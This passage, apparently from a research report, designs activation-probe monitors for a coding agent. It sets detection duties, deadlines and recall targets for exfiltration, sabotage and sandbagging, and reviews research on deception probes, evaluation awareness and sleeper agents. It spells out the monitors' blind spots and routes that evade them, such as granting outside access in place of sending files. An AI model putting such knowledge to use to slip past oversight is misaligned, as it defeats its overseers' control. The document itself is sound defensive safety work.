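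The other classes still affect the duty because they show what has to happen after the alarm. In Mylius's scenario, the delay comes from an argument about whether to stop valuable work. The organisation could settle that argument in advance by agreeing that a particular alarm will automatically block the agent's network access. The alarm would then prevent a theft, even though the monitor would be no better at detecting it.

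### Treating the monitor as a sensor

Mylius doesn't specify the monitor that would supply the missing feedback. One way to specify it is to treat it as a sensor, which is how Barrett and colleagues describe feedback in general.

Leveson and Thomas use an aircraft's brakes to show how to work out what a sensor should measure. They start with the controller's responsibilities, identify the information it needs to meet them, and then find feedback that would supply that information. The brake controller has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it needs to detect when the aircraft is skidding, which it can do from wheel speed. In the illustrative deployment, the security team has to stop the agent from sending out repository contents, so it needs to know when the agent is about to do so. A probe's score on each step might provide that information.

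A working sensor can still mislead a controller. When an aircraft's wheels lock, the wheel-speed sensor correctly reads zero, although the aircraft is still moving. If the controller treats zero as "stopped", it will release the brakes too soon. A probe could cause the same kind of mistake if it measured something that usually accompanies theft, such as handling large files, rather than theft itself.

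Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022), in *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, had already used STPA to design monitors for a car's automatic emergency brake. They turned loss scenarios into conditions that software could check while the car was running, then injected faults into a simulation. In one test the brake controller applied the brakes but failed to report it, so the speed controller kept accelerating. The gap to the obstacle shrank to 1.9 metres, below the safe minimum of 2.4. A monitor on the brake controller detected the fault well before then. The monitors on the speed controller and the network detected nothing, because those parts were working correctly.

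This is good evidence that the duty should include the place. For the illustrative agent, a filter at the edge of the organisation's network can detect data only as they leave, whereas a probe on the agent might detect the preparation several steps earlier. The car was easier in one respect, because Gautham and colleagues could write exact rules, such as "if the car is braking, release the throttle", and check them against signals with known meanings. No single number in an agent's activations is labelled "about to send the repository", so a probe can only estimate whether the agent is about to do so.

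### Setting the deadline and the response

Carlucci and colleagues treat speed as a hazard of its own, in which the agent acts faster than its overseers can detect a problem and step in. Inverting this hazard gives a condition that any deadline must meet:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time from the first detectable sign to the loss

Suppose each step in the illustrative deployment takes 20 seconds, and the agent starts preparing to send files three steps before it sends them. The organisation then has 60 seconds to intervene. Where the public documents that Carlucci and colleagues used specify a wait for human review, it is around 30 minutes. Even with a perfect probe, a reviewer would arrive about 29 minutes too late.

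Carlucci and colleagues' "if" constraint for this hazard is to slow the agent down or hold back its output until the overseers catch up. If the alarm automatically holds the suspicious command, only the scoring and the hold have to fit within 60 seconds, and the reviewer can take the full half hour. But every false alarm may then leave an engineer waiting for half an hour.

Shah and Flynn report that Google DeepMind's plan allows delayed review for low-risk actions that people can reverse, but calls for blocking particularly high-risk actions before they happen. Exfiltration belongs in the high-risk group because nobody can take back a repository once it has been copied.

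The response to an alarm also needs someone responsible for it and a way to test it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators working inside AI companies examine whether monitors cover enough traffic, identify harmful behaviour accurately, and trigger appropriate escalation and review. Evaluators can't judge whether an escalation was appropriate unless the organisation has written down what should happen after an alarm.

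### Choosing which steps to watch

A list of loss scenarios doesn't show whether a set of monitors leaves a route open. For this the team can arrange the scenarios as an attack tree, a technique that goes back at least to Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*. In the terms of *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (2024), a point that needs everything below it is an AND node, and one that needs only one branch is an OR node. A fuller tree for the illustrative agent might look like this:

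- Repository contents reach an outsider (AND)
  - The agent opens a route (OR)
    - The agent takes the files out itself (AND)
      - It reads the files
      - It sends them
    - The agent gives an outside account access to the files
  - Nobody stops the transfer in time (OR)
    - The alarm is missing or late
    - The security team doesn't act on the alarm in time
    - The order to stop never takes effect
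    - The session stops, but the transfer continues

The branch about opening a route supplies the behaviours to detect. The branch about stopping the transfer contains Thomas's four classes. It is an OR node, so the organisation has to deal with all four.

Suppose the organisation has a detector that catches every attempt to send files but nothing else. An agent that gives an outside account access to the files never sends them, so the detector doesn't raise an alarm. The organisation therefore needs to monitor every branch of an OR node. For an AND node, detecting either step is enough, because the agent has to both read the files and send them.

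This reasoning extends to trees of any size. *How hard can it be?* (2024) defines a minimal attack as a set of steps that reaches the top of the tree when no smaller part of the set would. On the agent's side of the illustrative tree there are two:

{read, send} and {give access}

A set of watched steps covers the tree if it contains at least one step from every minimal attack. Any successful attack includes a minimal one, so it must include a watched step. If some minimal attack contains no watched step, the agent can succeed by taking only unwatched steps.

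In the example, watching "send" alone fails the test. Watching "read" and "give access" passes, but it would be useless because a coding agent reads the repository in almost every session. Watching "send" and "give access" also passes, and both should be rare in harmless work. When the team can choose which step of an AND node to watch, it should pick one that is rare in harmless sessions.

The watched step must also leave enough time for detection and response. *Towards Efficient Attack Tree Generation from Attack Graphs for Unobservable Target Analysis* (2026) uses a "sequential AND" node for steps that must happen in a fixed order, as reading and sending must here. *Towards Model-based Run-time Cybersecurity* (2026) describes trees whose steps also carry times, from which an analyst can find the fastest attack. Detection and response together can take no longer than the shortest time from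 the watched step to the top of the tree. If the watched step is the last one, as "send" is, that time may be close to zero. The duty must then be to detect preparation to send, so the probe must score the step before its command runs.

The coverage rule applies only to branches that somebody has drawn, and it assumes that a monitor never misses a step it watches. Watching both steps of an AND node gives a second chance of detection if the detectors miss different cases.

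### Sabotage and the moment of reliance

Carlucci and colleagues provide most of the chain for sabotage. The loss is that people lose control over the company's infrastructure or code. The hazard is that AI-generated work enters the codebase "without effective independent verification". If this happens, the company must detect the unverified work, flag it, and stop it from spreading until someone has checked it. In STPA, the agent is a controller of the codebase, and the unsafe control action is that it writes code containing a security hole or other harmful content.

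That unsafe control action doesn't refer to intent. This follows the handbook's rule that an unsafe control action should describe the real situation and leave the controller's beliefs for the next stage. Intent appears only among the loss scenarios, where the analyst asks why the agent wrote the fault. The agent may have misread the task, lacked some information, or been working against its overseers. Tests and code review can catch the fault in all three cases. An internal-state monitor adds most when the harm is deliberate, because the activations might show that the agent knows about a fault that its code and comments hide.

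The deadline for raising an alarm is looser than for exfiltration. Suppose the illustrative agent plants its fault in the billing software on Monday. A reviewer merges the change into the shared code on Tuesday, the new version goes live on Friday, and the first invoices go out on the 30th. If the alarm comes before the merge, the organisation only has to reject the change. By Friday, other engineers may have built on the faulty code, and someone has to trace everything that depends on it. If the alarm comes after the 30th, customers have already received incorrect bills.

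The deadline therefore depends on when other people or systems begin to rely on the work, which here is the merge on Tuesday. A slow monitor that reads the whole session after it ends could meet this deadline, but the merge will wait for the monitor's score only if someone makes the score a condition of merging. Automation can bring the deadline forward. In one pattern that Carlucci and colleagues describe, automated systems have already picked up the harmful output when the order to stop arrives. If the illustrative organisation merged code automatically once it passed the tests, its deadline might be minutes away.

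Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) describes a threat category that Google DeepMind calls "work sabotage", such as agents that quietly degrade research on alignment or safety. A false result does its harm when someone bases a decision on it, so the sabotage has to be detected before that decision. Research has no equivalent of a code merge to mark when people start relying on a result.

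Some sabotage, such as deleting the billing records, harms the organisation as soon as the command runs, so detecting it needs the same deadline as detecting exfiltration. Shah and Flynn report that Google DeepMind's live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent lets the company respond in real time to problems such as unintentional data deletion. In a tree for sabotage, planting a fault, falsifying a result and destroying data would be branches of one OR node, and each needs its own duty. The planted-fault branch is an AND node, because the agent has to write the fault, the fault has to pass review, and someone has to rely on the code. Watching the writing is therefore enough to cover that branch.

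### Sandbagging and the release decision

If an agent holds back in a test, the harm comes later, when someone trusts the score and gives the agent more access than the safeguards can handle. Carlucci and colleagues describe this hazard as safeguards that don't match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy.

The command that leads to this hazard is the decision to release the model or widen its access. Carlucci and colleagues' table of unsafe control actions covers seven commands, such as ending a session, changing permissions and writing code, but not this one, so an analyst who worked from it could easily miss sandbagging. Their separate study of public documents includes two such decisions. One sets how widely the company may deploy a model, and the other allows temporary internal use before a full audit. The documents don't specify what information reaches the person who makes either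 decision.

For the illustrative organisation, the unsafe control action would be managers giving the agent wider access when its real ability to find security holes exceeds what the safeguards can contain. The loss scenario is a feedback failure in which the agent scored low because it held back. Like the speed reading from a locked wheel, the test score is correct but misleading, because the agent performed below its ability.

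The monitor therefore has to run during the test. Monitoring the 10,000 daily sessions would be too late, because the managers will already have made their decision. The alarm has to come before that decision, which may be days away, or sooner if the organisation allows temporary use before the audit is complete. The right response to an alarm is to set the score aside, repeat the test under different conditions, and delay the decision until the results make sense. Nobody needs to interrupt the agent when the alarm sounds.

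Carlucci and colleagues' "if" constraint adds a requirement that applies after release. If the model's capabilities turn out to exceed the safeguards, the company must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the model may do. For example, an engineer might notice that the agent is finding security holes in daily work that it had missed in the test. Noticing this requires no access to activations, so ordinary monitoring should cover it.

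A system can also get a misleading score without holding back. Carlucci and colleagues identify a hazard in which the system under evaluation influences the evaluation criteria, the monitoring tools or the training data. For example, a coding agent may have access to the tests that will later be used to judge it or its successor. This is another branch of an OR node, and the monitor needs a duty to detect it in ordinary coding sessions, long before any test takes place.

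### Eight duties for the illustrative deployment

If reviewers can't handle all the alarms, the organisation can rank its duties by the losses behind them, because STPA links every scenario to a loss. All the entries below are illustrative. The duty about a second session comes from Mylius's late shutdown. Since the sessions share one model, a second alarm while people are still discussing the first is a reason to act without waiting for them to finish.

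| Loss | Behaviour to detect | Place | Deadline | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exfiltration | The agent prepares to send repository contents outside the organisation | Every step of sessions with repository access | Before the command runs | Hold the command and page a reviewer |
| Exfiltration | The agent prepares to give an outside account access to the repository | Every step of sessions that can change access settings | Before the change takes effect | Hold the change and page a reviewer |
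| Exfiltration | A second session shows either exfiltration behaviour while the first alarm is under review | All running sessions | Before the second session's command runs | Block network access for all sessions automatically |
| Sabotage | The agent knowingly writes faulty code | Every step that edits code | Before the merge | Block the merge and assign an independent reviewer |
| Sabotage | The agent prepares to destroy data that its task gives it no reason to touch | Every step of every session | Before the command runs | Hold the command and ask the engineer |
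| Sabotage | The agent knowingly reports a false result | Every step that writes up results | Before anyone bases a decision on the result | Mark the result as unverified and repeat the work |
| Sandbagging | The agent deliberately underperforms in a capability test | Every item of the test | Before the decision on wider access | Set the score aside, retest and delay the decision |
| Sandbagging | The agent alters a test that will judge it or its successor | Sessions with access to test code | Before the next use of the test | Restore the test from an independent copy |

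## Choosing the internal signal that stands for each behaviour

A detection duty describes something an agent does, such as preparing to send repository contents outside the organisation, but a probe can only detect a property that the model's activations represent. For each duty, the team must therefore choose an internal signal, which is a property that is present when the behaviour occurs and rarely otherwise.

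A probe may learn a different signal from the one its designers wanted. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) gave an agent a secret, such as a software deployment token, and told it never to share the secret. A second agent then asked for it over up to 20 rounds. A linear probe read the first agent's activations just before each reply or command. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless cases, the probe caught 82% of the cases where the agent gave the secret away. But it also flagged disclosures that the rules permitted, so it was detecting disclosure more than rule-breaking.

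Four signals are plausible for the illustrative deployment: a statement the model believes is false, an action it recognises as harmful, the handling of protected data, and a belief that it is being tested. For each signal, the team needs to know how to label training examples and when the behaviour can happen without it. The four do not include intent to deceive, although sabotage and sandbagging are deliberate by definition.

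### Why intent is hard to label

To train and test a probe for deceptive intent, someone has to decide which examples show it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have examples they can label with confidence.

Some deception may be only habit. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be tricking its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation. Similarly, one of Anthropic's sleeper agents, a model that inserts security flaws whenever it reads "2024", may have no plan to fool anyone. To tell the difference, researchers have to vary the circumstances and see whether the behaviour adapts.

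Role-play also makes it hard to tell which answers are dishonest. In one example from the MASK benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent after a security breach, and the president asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, adding stage directions about the agent's rigid posture and steady voice. MASK labels this answer dishonest, but the model may have been writing fiction.

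A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief, which would make "I am Qwen" a mistake rather than a lie.

Reviewers may be unable to determine the label from the transcript, since a withheld answer can look exactly like a wrong one. This makes an intent monitor harder to test as well as to train. When testers look for cases that the monitor misses, many of those they find will be ones on which human reviewers disagree, and a miss on such a case is weak evidence that the monitor is at fault. Reviewers can agree much more easily on whether the repository left the organisation.

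Smith and colleagues consider two substitutes for human labels. The first is to label a response as deceptive when the model's written reasoning includes a plan to deceive. This is easy, but it mislabels a response as honest whenever the model deceives without writing down its plan. The second is to train a model to hold a belief and lie about it, but researchers must still establish that the model holds the belief.

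A deception probe might generalise from simple cases to planned deception, but nobody could demonstrate that it had. A recall requirement is meaningless for a behaviour that nobody can label, so a team can do better with a narrower target.

### A statement the model believes false

Hollinsworth and colleagues drop intent and train their probes to detect knowing falsehoods. In their definition, C is everything in the transcript before the model's final response, including its reasoning. The transcript contains a knowing falsehood for a model M if the response asserts at least one statement s for which

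Bel_M(not s | C)

This means that M, given C, believes s to be false. Because the definition depends on the model's belief, a knowing falsehood can happen to be true. For example, if the agent wrongly believes a file is missing and reports that it is there, the report is true but still a knowing falsehood.

The definition is only as good as the test for belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any one of three:

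- Contextual evidence: the transcript clearly shows the fact. The illustrative agent runs the billing tests, the log lists three failures, and the agent reports that every test passed.
- Neutral elicitation: the transcript contains some pressure to say something false, and the model says the opposite once researchers remove the pressure and change as little else as possible. Asked plainly, the agent names a security hole in a file. Told that a high score will cost it access, it calls the file safe.
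- Training-instilled belief: the model did well on training data that it could have mastered only by absorbing the fact. Engineers train a copy of the agent to favour one supplier, and it denies having a favourite.

A falsehood that meets the first test is contextual, because the transcript alone is enough to label it. All other knowing falsehoods are introspective, and labelling them requires knowledge of the particular model. Falsehoods about well-known facts fall between the two. Strictly, they belong under the third test, but we can assume that any competent model knows these facts, so the labels carry over between models.

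The training set uses contextual labels because they are easy to produce and can be reused. About three-quarters of its 163,016 transcripts come from existing datasets, with a follow-up question added. For example, if the assistant has just given a deceptive answer and the user asks whether it was accurate, "yes" is a falsehood and "no" is an honest admission. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, and they acknowledge that most of the conversations are artificial. The approach also relies on the assumption that probes trained on contextual falsehoods will detect introspective ones, which they did in most of the tests.

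### Harm without a false statement

The definition leaves out deceptive intent, misleading truths and anything that isn't a statement, such as a silent theft. To cover silent actions, Hollinsworth and colleagues add a question after each command, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and write the answer "No." for the model. If the agent has just done something it knows nobody requested, that answer is a knowing falsehood. They then repeat this with "Yes." and subtract one probe score from the other, which removes any bias the session adds to both. Probes used this way caught more hidden sabotage than text monitors that saw only the agent's actions.

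| Case in the illustrative deployment | Knowing falsehood without a follow-up question? |
| --- | --- |
| The agent reports that tests passed when the log shows failures | Yes, contextual |
| The agent plants a fault and writes that the change is safe | Yes, usually introspective |
| The agent plants a fault and adds no comment | No |
| The agent gives a test answer that it knows to be wrong | Yes, introspective |
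| The agent stops looking for security holes early and lists only those it found | No |
| The agent copies the repository to an outside server and says nothing | No |
| The agent does the same and reports, truthfully, that it made a backup | No, because the statement is true but misleading |

A follow-up question could in principle cover all four of the cases marked "no", but its wording matters. In one set of long sessions, the general question gave false positives, and the researchers had to ask about "a hidden side task" instead. Their agents were told to pursue a side task, whereas an agent acting on its own initiative might not think of its sabotage as one. The illustrative organisation would do better to ask about the duty itself, for example whether the agent has added a fault that it hasn't reported. For exfiltration, it would also have to ask after the agent writes the command and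 before the command runs, and test the probe at that point.

A follow-up question can't help if the model doesn't believe it has done anything wrong. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a model that others had trained to hold back in mathematics and deny doing so. Their probe separated its false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of only 63%. Further checks suggested that the model often didn't believe it had this goal, and the AUROC rose to 93% once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. This is a problem for a sandbagging monitor, because holding back may be a trained habit that the model doesn't recognise in itself.

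The belief may also depend on who the user is. Another model learned to steer paying business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. With such a customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false-positive rate. With a free user, who did not trigger the steering, it caught 2% of the same denials. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free users, one that "believes" it has no hidden goal. A clean result from an audit before deployment is therefore weak evidence about later sessions, and the probe has to run in the sessions where the harm could occur.

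### Harmful actions and protected data

Some duties concern actions more than statements, such as deleting the billing records or giving an outside account access to the repository. For these, the signal would be the model's internal representation of the action as forbidden. To get labels, the team can stage sessions whose instructions plainly forbid the action, then check the logs to see whether the model took it. Hollinsworth and colleagues had a language model mark each action as serving the main task or the hidden one, and labelled every step from the first hidden-task action onwards as positive. Those labels suit a monitor for whether the agent has acted on the hidden task so far, but a duty to hold one dangerous command needs a label on that command.

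This signal is absent when the agent doesn't recognise the harm. If an engineer asks it to clear out old records and it misreads which ones are old, it may delete live data without the signal appearing in its activations. Google DeepMind found that most flagged events came from misreading or overeagerness, which suggests that such cases will be common.

For exfiltration, the team can look for the handling of protected data rather than for beliefs. Raghav labelled a leak whenever the exact secret appeared in the agent's output, a test that needs no human judgement. Scoring began only after the agent had read the secret, because otherwise the probe could have scored well by detecting the reading. Scoring stopped at the first leak, because after that the probe could have detected the secret in the conversation.

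Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, trained a probe to detect requests that lead a model to draw on passwords and other credentials in its context. A language model processes text from left to right, so the activations at a password can't reflect a later request, and the probe instead uses activations from the end of the prompt, after both. It reached an AUROC of 0.998, which they describe as a controlled laboratory result, obtained with credentials whose positions they knew. They also excluded credentials that an agent passes to other software as part of a command. A coding agent does much of its work through commands, so the result doesn't cover the route that matters most in the illustrative deployment.

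A repository differs from a password in two ways. It isn't a single string, so the team has to decide how much copied code counts as a leak. The agent also handles it in almost every session, so the signal has to indicate that its contents are about to reach an outsider. That signal would still miss an agent that gives an outside account access to the repository.

Raghav's probe also needs better examples. If every disclosure in the training data is forbidden, the data doesn't train the probe to distinguish disclosing from breaking a rule. Adding sessions in which the agent shares the same kind of material with permission, and labelling them harmless, would address this.

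### Belief that it is being tested

Probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, provide some evidence for this remedy. Evaluation awareness is the fourth candidate signal and bears mainly on sandbagging. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early probe, built by comparing the activations for "yes" and "no" as answers to a question about whether the model was being evaluated. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.816 and classed 94% of the prompts in a sandbagging dataset as tests.

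Devbunova (2026) asked whether such probes detect testing or only a test's format, in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* Most training sets contrast exam questions with casual chat, so their test prompts are always multiple choice and their ordinary requests never are. A probe trained on such a set classed 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests when Devbunova rewrote them in an exam format. When the training data also included test prompts in a conversational style and ordinary requests in an exam style, the figure fell to 7.2%. The study used one small model and tested the improved probe on prompts from the same sources as its training data, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise the sources.

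Even with a perfect format, we would not know what the model believed. A benchmark prompt is a test whether or not the model notices, and asking the model if it noticed changes the prompt. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to label when a model recognised a test by training it to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it did, without mentioning the recognition in its reasoning. They applied ten linear probes and two other kinds of activation reader, all built on the original model so that none had learned what the sign meant. None could reliably predict when the sign would appear.

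The sign is an imperfect label. It appeared in nearly every answer to one set of exam questions but in only 0.2% of runs in a simulated office where an agent is tempted to misbehave. The original model had voiced suspicion about the purpose of that simulation in 13.5% of runs. The negative result therefore applies mostly to exam-like questions, which look quite different from a test of how well an agent finds security holes.

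*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. Linear probes could separate tests from ordinary use in all six models examined, although the models' outputs only partly reflected the difference. But separating two sets of prompts is easier than determining how a model interpreted a single prompt.

Evaluation awareness would be a weak signal for sandbagging even if probes could detect it accurately. It can be present when a model performs at full ability, and a model trained to underperform may do so without it. The illustrative organisation could use the probe score to find and rewrite test items that look artificial, but it shouldn't treat a high score as an alarm.

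### What activations can add to the text

It is tempting to think that activations hold information that no text monitor could have. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows when this is wrong. Let O be everything a text monitor can see at a given moment, A the activations that the model computes from O, and Y the outcome, such as whether the agent will leak the repository. If the model computes A from O by a fixed procedure, A = f(O), then

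I(Y; A | O) = 0

The left-hand side is the information A adds about Y once O is known. It is zero because O completely determines A. Any alarm rule based on activations, h(A), is also a rule based on the text, h(f(O)), so the best possible text monitor is at least as good as the best possible probe.

The best possible text monitor might have to repeat the model's own computation, so it may be impossible to build or need too much compute to run. Probes can therefore still be the better choice in practice. Gao found that saving one layer's activations caused no measurable delay for a single request, and that activations improved recall over simpler text-based readers in two of four settings.

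A fair comparison gives the text monitor the same training as the probe. In Raghav's experiment, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.98, and a commercial language model that read the conversation without any training on leaks reached 0.75. A simple classifier that only counted words, trained on the same labelled cases as the probe, reached 0.96, so most of the probe's advantage over the language model came from the labels. The two monitors should also be compared at the same point in the conversation. A probe that reads the prompt will beat a text monitor that waits for the reply, but a text monitor could read the prompt too.

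The result no longer applies when the text monitor is given less information than the model had. Gao says that a claim about a probe must state any such omission. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared probes with text monitors that were given neither the agent's reasoning nor its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a session). This may explain part of the probes' lead.

The information missing from the text can also be in the model's weights. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that gave the same denial of the same hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely. No reader of the text could tell which was lying, but a probe separated them with an AUROC of 99.5%. This doesn't contradict Gao, whose result assumes one fixed model. Here, training had changed the weights, and the text didn't show the change.

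The illustrative organisation runs its own agent and can give a text monitor the whole session, including the reasoning. For exfiltration and most sabotage, it should therefore justify a probe by showing that it costs less, runs faster or needs less data. The case for reading activations is stronger when the team suspects that training has given the model a goal or habit that its text doesn't reveal.

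### Rules built from small concepts

A probe trained on one broad label, such as "exfiltration", can learn to react to anything on the same subject. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a classifier to recognise 23 small concepts, called cognitive elements, and combines them into rules using AND, OR and NOT. Its rule for phishing, in which a message tricks people into giving up information, requires the model to be creating content and doing at least one of the following: telling someone to click something, telling them to hand something over, or dealing with personal information.

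The training data for a concept such as "making a threat" comes from a few hundred short threatening sentences, which the model is asked to revise while thinking about threats. The model's activations during the revision become the examples. Each is labelled with the concept the model was told to think about, so nobody has to judge its intentions. At run time, the classifier scores the text as the model produces it, and software checks which concepts have appeared within a chosen window. If a rule fires, a reviewer can see which concepts and words triggered it.

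For the illustrative agent, one rule could cover two exfiltration duties:

hold the command if (sending repository contents OR granting repository access) AND outside party

The organisation could later add an approved partner as an exception without retraining the classifier, provided the classifier already recognised the partner as a concept.

Rozenfeld and colleagues compared their rules with a classifier trained on one label for each kind of misuse. The classifier flagged 35% of harmless conversations about similar subjects in the phishing category and 7% on average, while the rules flagged almost none. However, the rules flagged 8.8% of a set of ordinary chats, a rate that would produce 880 false alarms a day in the illustrative deployment.

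The choice of window also matters. In the experiments, it usually spanned a whole conversation, so the concepts in a rule didn't have to occur together. A coding agent might read the repository at step 2 and download a public software package at step 15, which could satisfy a loosely written rule even though nothing left the organisation. A window of one or two steps would suit this duty better.

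The evidence for GAVEL comes from synthetic conversations about nine kinds of misuse, such as scams and hate speech, not from agents that sabotage code. A combination of topics also cannot establish that an agent knows its code is faulty. GAVEL is therefore most promising for exfiltration and destructive actions, which the team can describe without referring to what the agent believes.

### Signals and fallbacks for the eight duties

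Since each signal can be absent when the behaviour occurs, every duty needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the signal. For sandbagging, the fallback may be better than the monitor: it is elicitation, further training that draws out a model's full ability. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that probe-based detection varies from model to model and generalises poorly across types of deception. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) found probes promising, but hard to validate and hard to supply with suitable harmless examples for comparison. It suggests prioritising elicitation, which also addresses unintentional underperformance, so nobody has to decide whether the model meant to hold back.

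For exfiltration, ordinary data-leakage tools work when they can recognise the content or a policy breach at the network's edge. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) points out that they are poorly suited to cases where an agent misuses a connection it is allowed to use. The system then has to check whether the agent should be taking that action.

Decoys can provide a second check. Chauhan and Revankar plant fake credentials among the real ones and raise an alarm if a fake appears in the output. With m real credentials, k fakes and a detector that misses a share β of leaked fakes, the chance of catching the leak of one credential chosen at random is

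k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

With two real credentials, eight fakes and a 5% miss rate, this comes to 0.8 × 0.95 = 76%. The formula assumes the agent can't tell the fakes from the real ones.

The entries below are illustrative, like the duties themselves.

| Duty: detect that the agent… | Signal, and source of labels | Absent when | Fallback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prepares to send repository contents outside | Imminent disclosure to an outsider; staged transfers, some permitted and some forbidden | The agent takes the destination for an internal one | Block unlisted destinations; plant decoys |
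| Prepares to give an outside account access | Recognised forbidden action; staged changes to access settings | The agent takes the account for a colleague's | Require a person's approval for new accounts |
| Shows either behaviour in a second session | The two signals above, compared across sessions | Both signals are absent in the second session | Watch for unusual transfers across the network |
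| Knowingly writes faulty code | False "no" to a question about unreported faults; staged faults, some planted and some accidental | The agent doesn't believe it has planted a fault | Tests and independent code review |
| Prepares to destroy data without reason | Recognised forbidden action; staged deletions | The agent misreads its task | Limited permissions and backups |
| Knowingly reports a false result | Contextual falsehood; reports that contradict their logs | The report is true but misleading | Repeat the work independently |
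| Deliberately underperforms in a test | Introspective falsehood; answers that change when an incentive is removed | The agent stops early, or doesn't believe it is holding back | Elicit full ability and retest |
| Alters a test that will judge it or its successor | Recognised forbidden action; staged edits to test files | The agent thinks it is repairing the test | Compare the files with an independent copy |

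## Setting the required recall

The 80% recall in the example exfiltration requirement was only a placeholder. To replace it, the organisation has to work out how much harm to expect from a monitor that misses one attempt in five. Chemical plants face the same kind of question about their alarms and shut-off valves, and many use layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) to answer it. As HSE Blog's *Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA)* explains, analysts take one cause and one consequence and assess whether the safeguards between them reduce the risk enough.

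### A budget for losses

An accident happens only if something sets it off and every layer of protection then fails. Purdue University presents this as a simplified event tree, in which the analyst multiplies the yearly frequency of the initiating event by the failure probability of each layer. The result is the number of accidents to expect in a year. Analysts can also run the calculation backwards, leaving one layer's probability blank and solving for the value that just meets the target. With the monitor as the blank layer, the condition is

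attempts per year × chance that the other safeguards fail × (1 − recall) ≤ tolerable losses per year

Writing A for the attempts, p for the chance that the other safeguards fail and L for the tolerable losses, this becomes

recall ≥ 1 − L / (A × p)

Suppose the illustrative agent makes 20 attempts a year to send out repository contents. The network filter and other safeguards fail to stop 10% of them, and the organisation will tolerate 0.05 losses a year, or one every 20 years. Without a monitor, the organisation could expect 20 × 0.1 = 2 losses a year. The monitor can therefore miss at most 0.05 ÷ 2 = 2.5% of attempts, so the required recall is 97.5%. A monitor with the placeholder recall of 80% would allow 0.4 losses a year, or one every two and a half years.

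The same calculation works for sabotage and sandbagging. The numbers in the table below are also illustrative. For sabotage, the other safeguards are tests and code review, which miss half of the planted faults. For sandbagging, the agent holds back in four capability tests a year, and further training fails to draw out its full ability in one of them.

| Loss | Attempts a year | Chance that other safeguards fail | Tolerable losses a year | Required recall |
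| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repository contents leave the organisation | 20 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 97.5% |
| A planted fault reaches the billing software | 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 95% |
| A misleading test score leads to wider access | 4 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 90% |

The tolerable loss rate is a choice that depends on how bad the loss would be. Primatech's *Layers of Protection Analysis* explains that LOPA usually describes severity by a category and likelihood by a number, such as severity level 2 and a frequency of one in 10,000 years. The illustrative organisation could set one tolerable rate for leaks of a minor file and a much lower one for leaks of the whole repository. If it could tolerate one minor leak every two years, the required recall for minor leaks would be only 75%.

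A better monitor is one of several ways to stay within the budget. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the company's defences as model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Alignment should reduce the number of attempts, while sandboxing (running the agent in a closed environment) and blocking reduce the chance that an attempt gets through. If the illustrative organisation's filter let through only 1% of attempts, the required recall would drop from 97.5% to 75%. Improving the filter may well be easier than improving the probe by the same amount. If the filter let through only 0.2%, the expected losses without a monitor would be 0.04 a year, which is within the budget, so the organisation wouldn't need a probe for exfiltration by this route.

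Routes to the same loss have to share its budget. The agent could also give an outside account access to the repository, and a network filter is less useful against this route. Suppose 10 of the 20 attempts take it and the other safeguards stop only half of them. If each route gets half the budget, the probe for sending files still needs a recall of 97.5%, but the probe for access changes needs 99.5%. A single recall requirement for "exfiltration" would hide this difference.

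Like the simple fault tree, the formula assumes that safeguards fail independently. GE's *LOPA Workflow*, a software manual, states that a protection layer must meet the independence, specificity, dependability and auditability requirements of the standard IEC 61511. Independence is the hardest of these to establish for a monitor. If every attempt the probe misses also gets past the filter, expected losses rise from 0.05 a year to 0.5. The organisation can avoid this underestimate by measuring the probe's recall on the attempts the filter fails to stop.

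### Failure on demand and the integrity bands

Process engineers would express a recall of 97.5% as a probability of failure on demand of 0.025. Primatech uses the term for the chance that a protection system fails when needed. For a monitor, each attempt is a demand, and an alarm after the deadline counts as a failure.

The probe is only one part of the function. Lundteigen and Rausand's teaching slides, *Chapter 2. Concepts and Requirements*, describe a protection system as having sensors, a logic solver that decides what to do, and final elements such as shutdown valves. In the illustrative deployment, these would be the probe, the software that compares its score with the threshold, and the mechanism that holds the command. If the hold fails on 1% of alarms, the probe needs a recall of 0.975 ÷ 0.99, or about 98.5%, for the whole function to reach 97.5%.

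The international standard IEC 61508 sorts safety systems of this kind into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The first two columns below come from Lundteigen and Rausand, and the third is the second converted to recall.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Numerically equivalent recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 90% to 99% |
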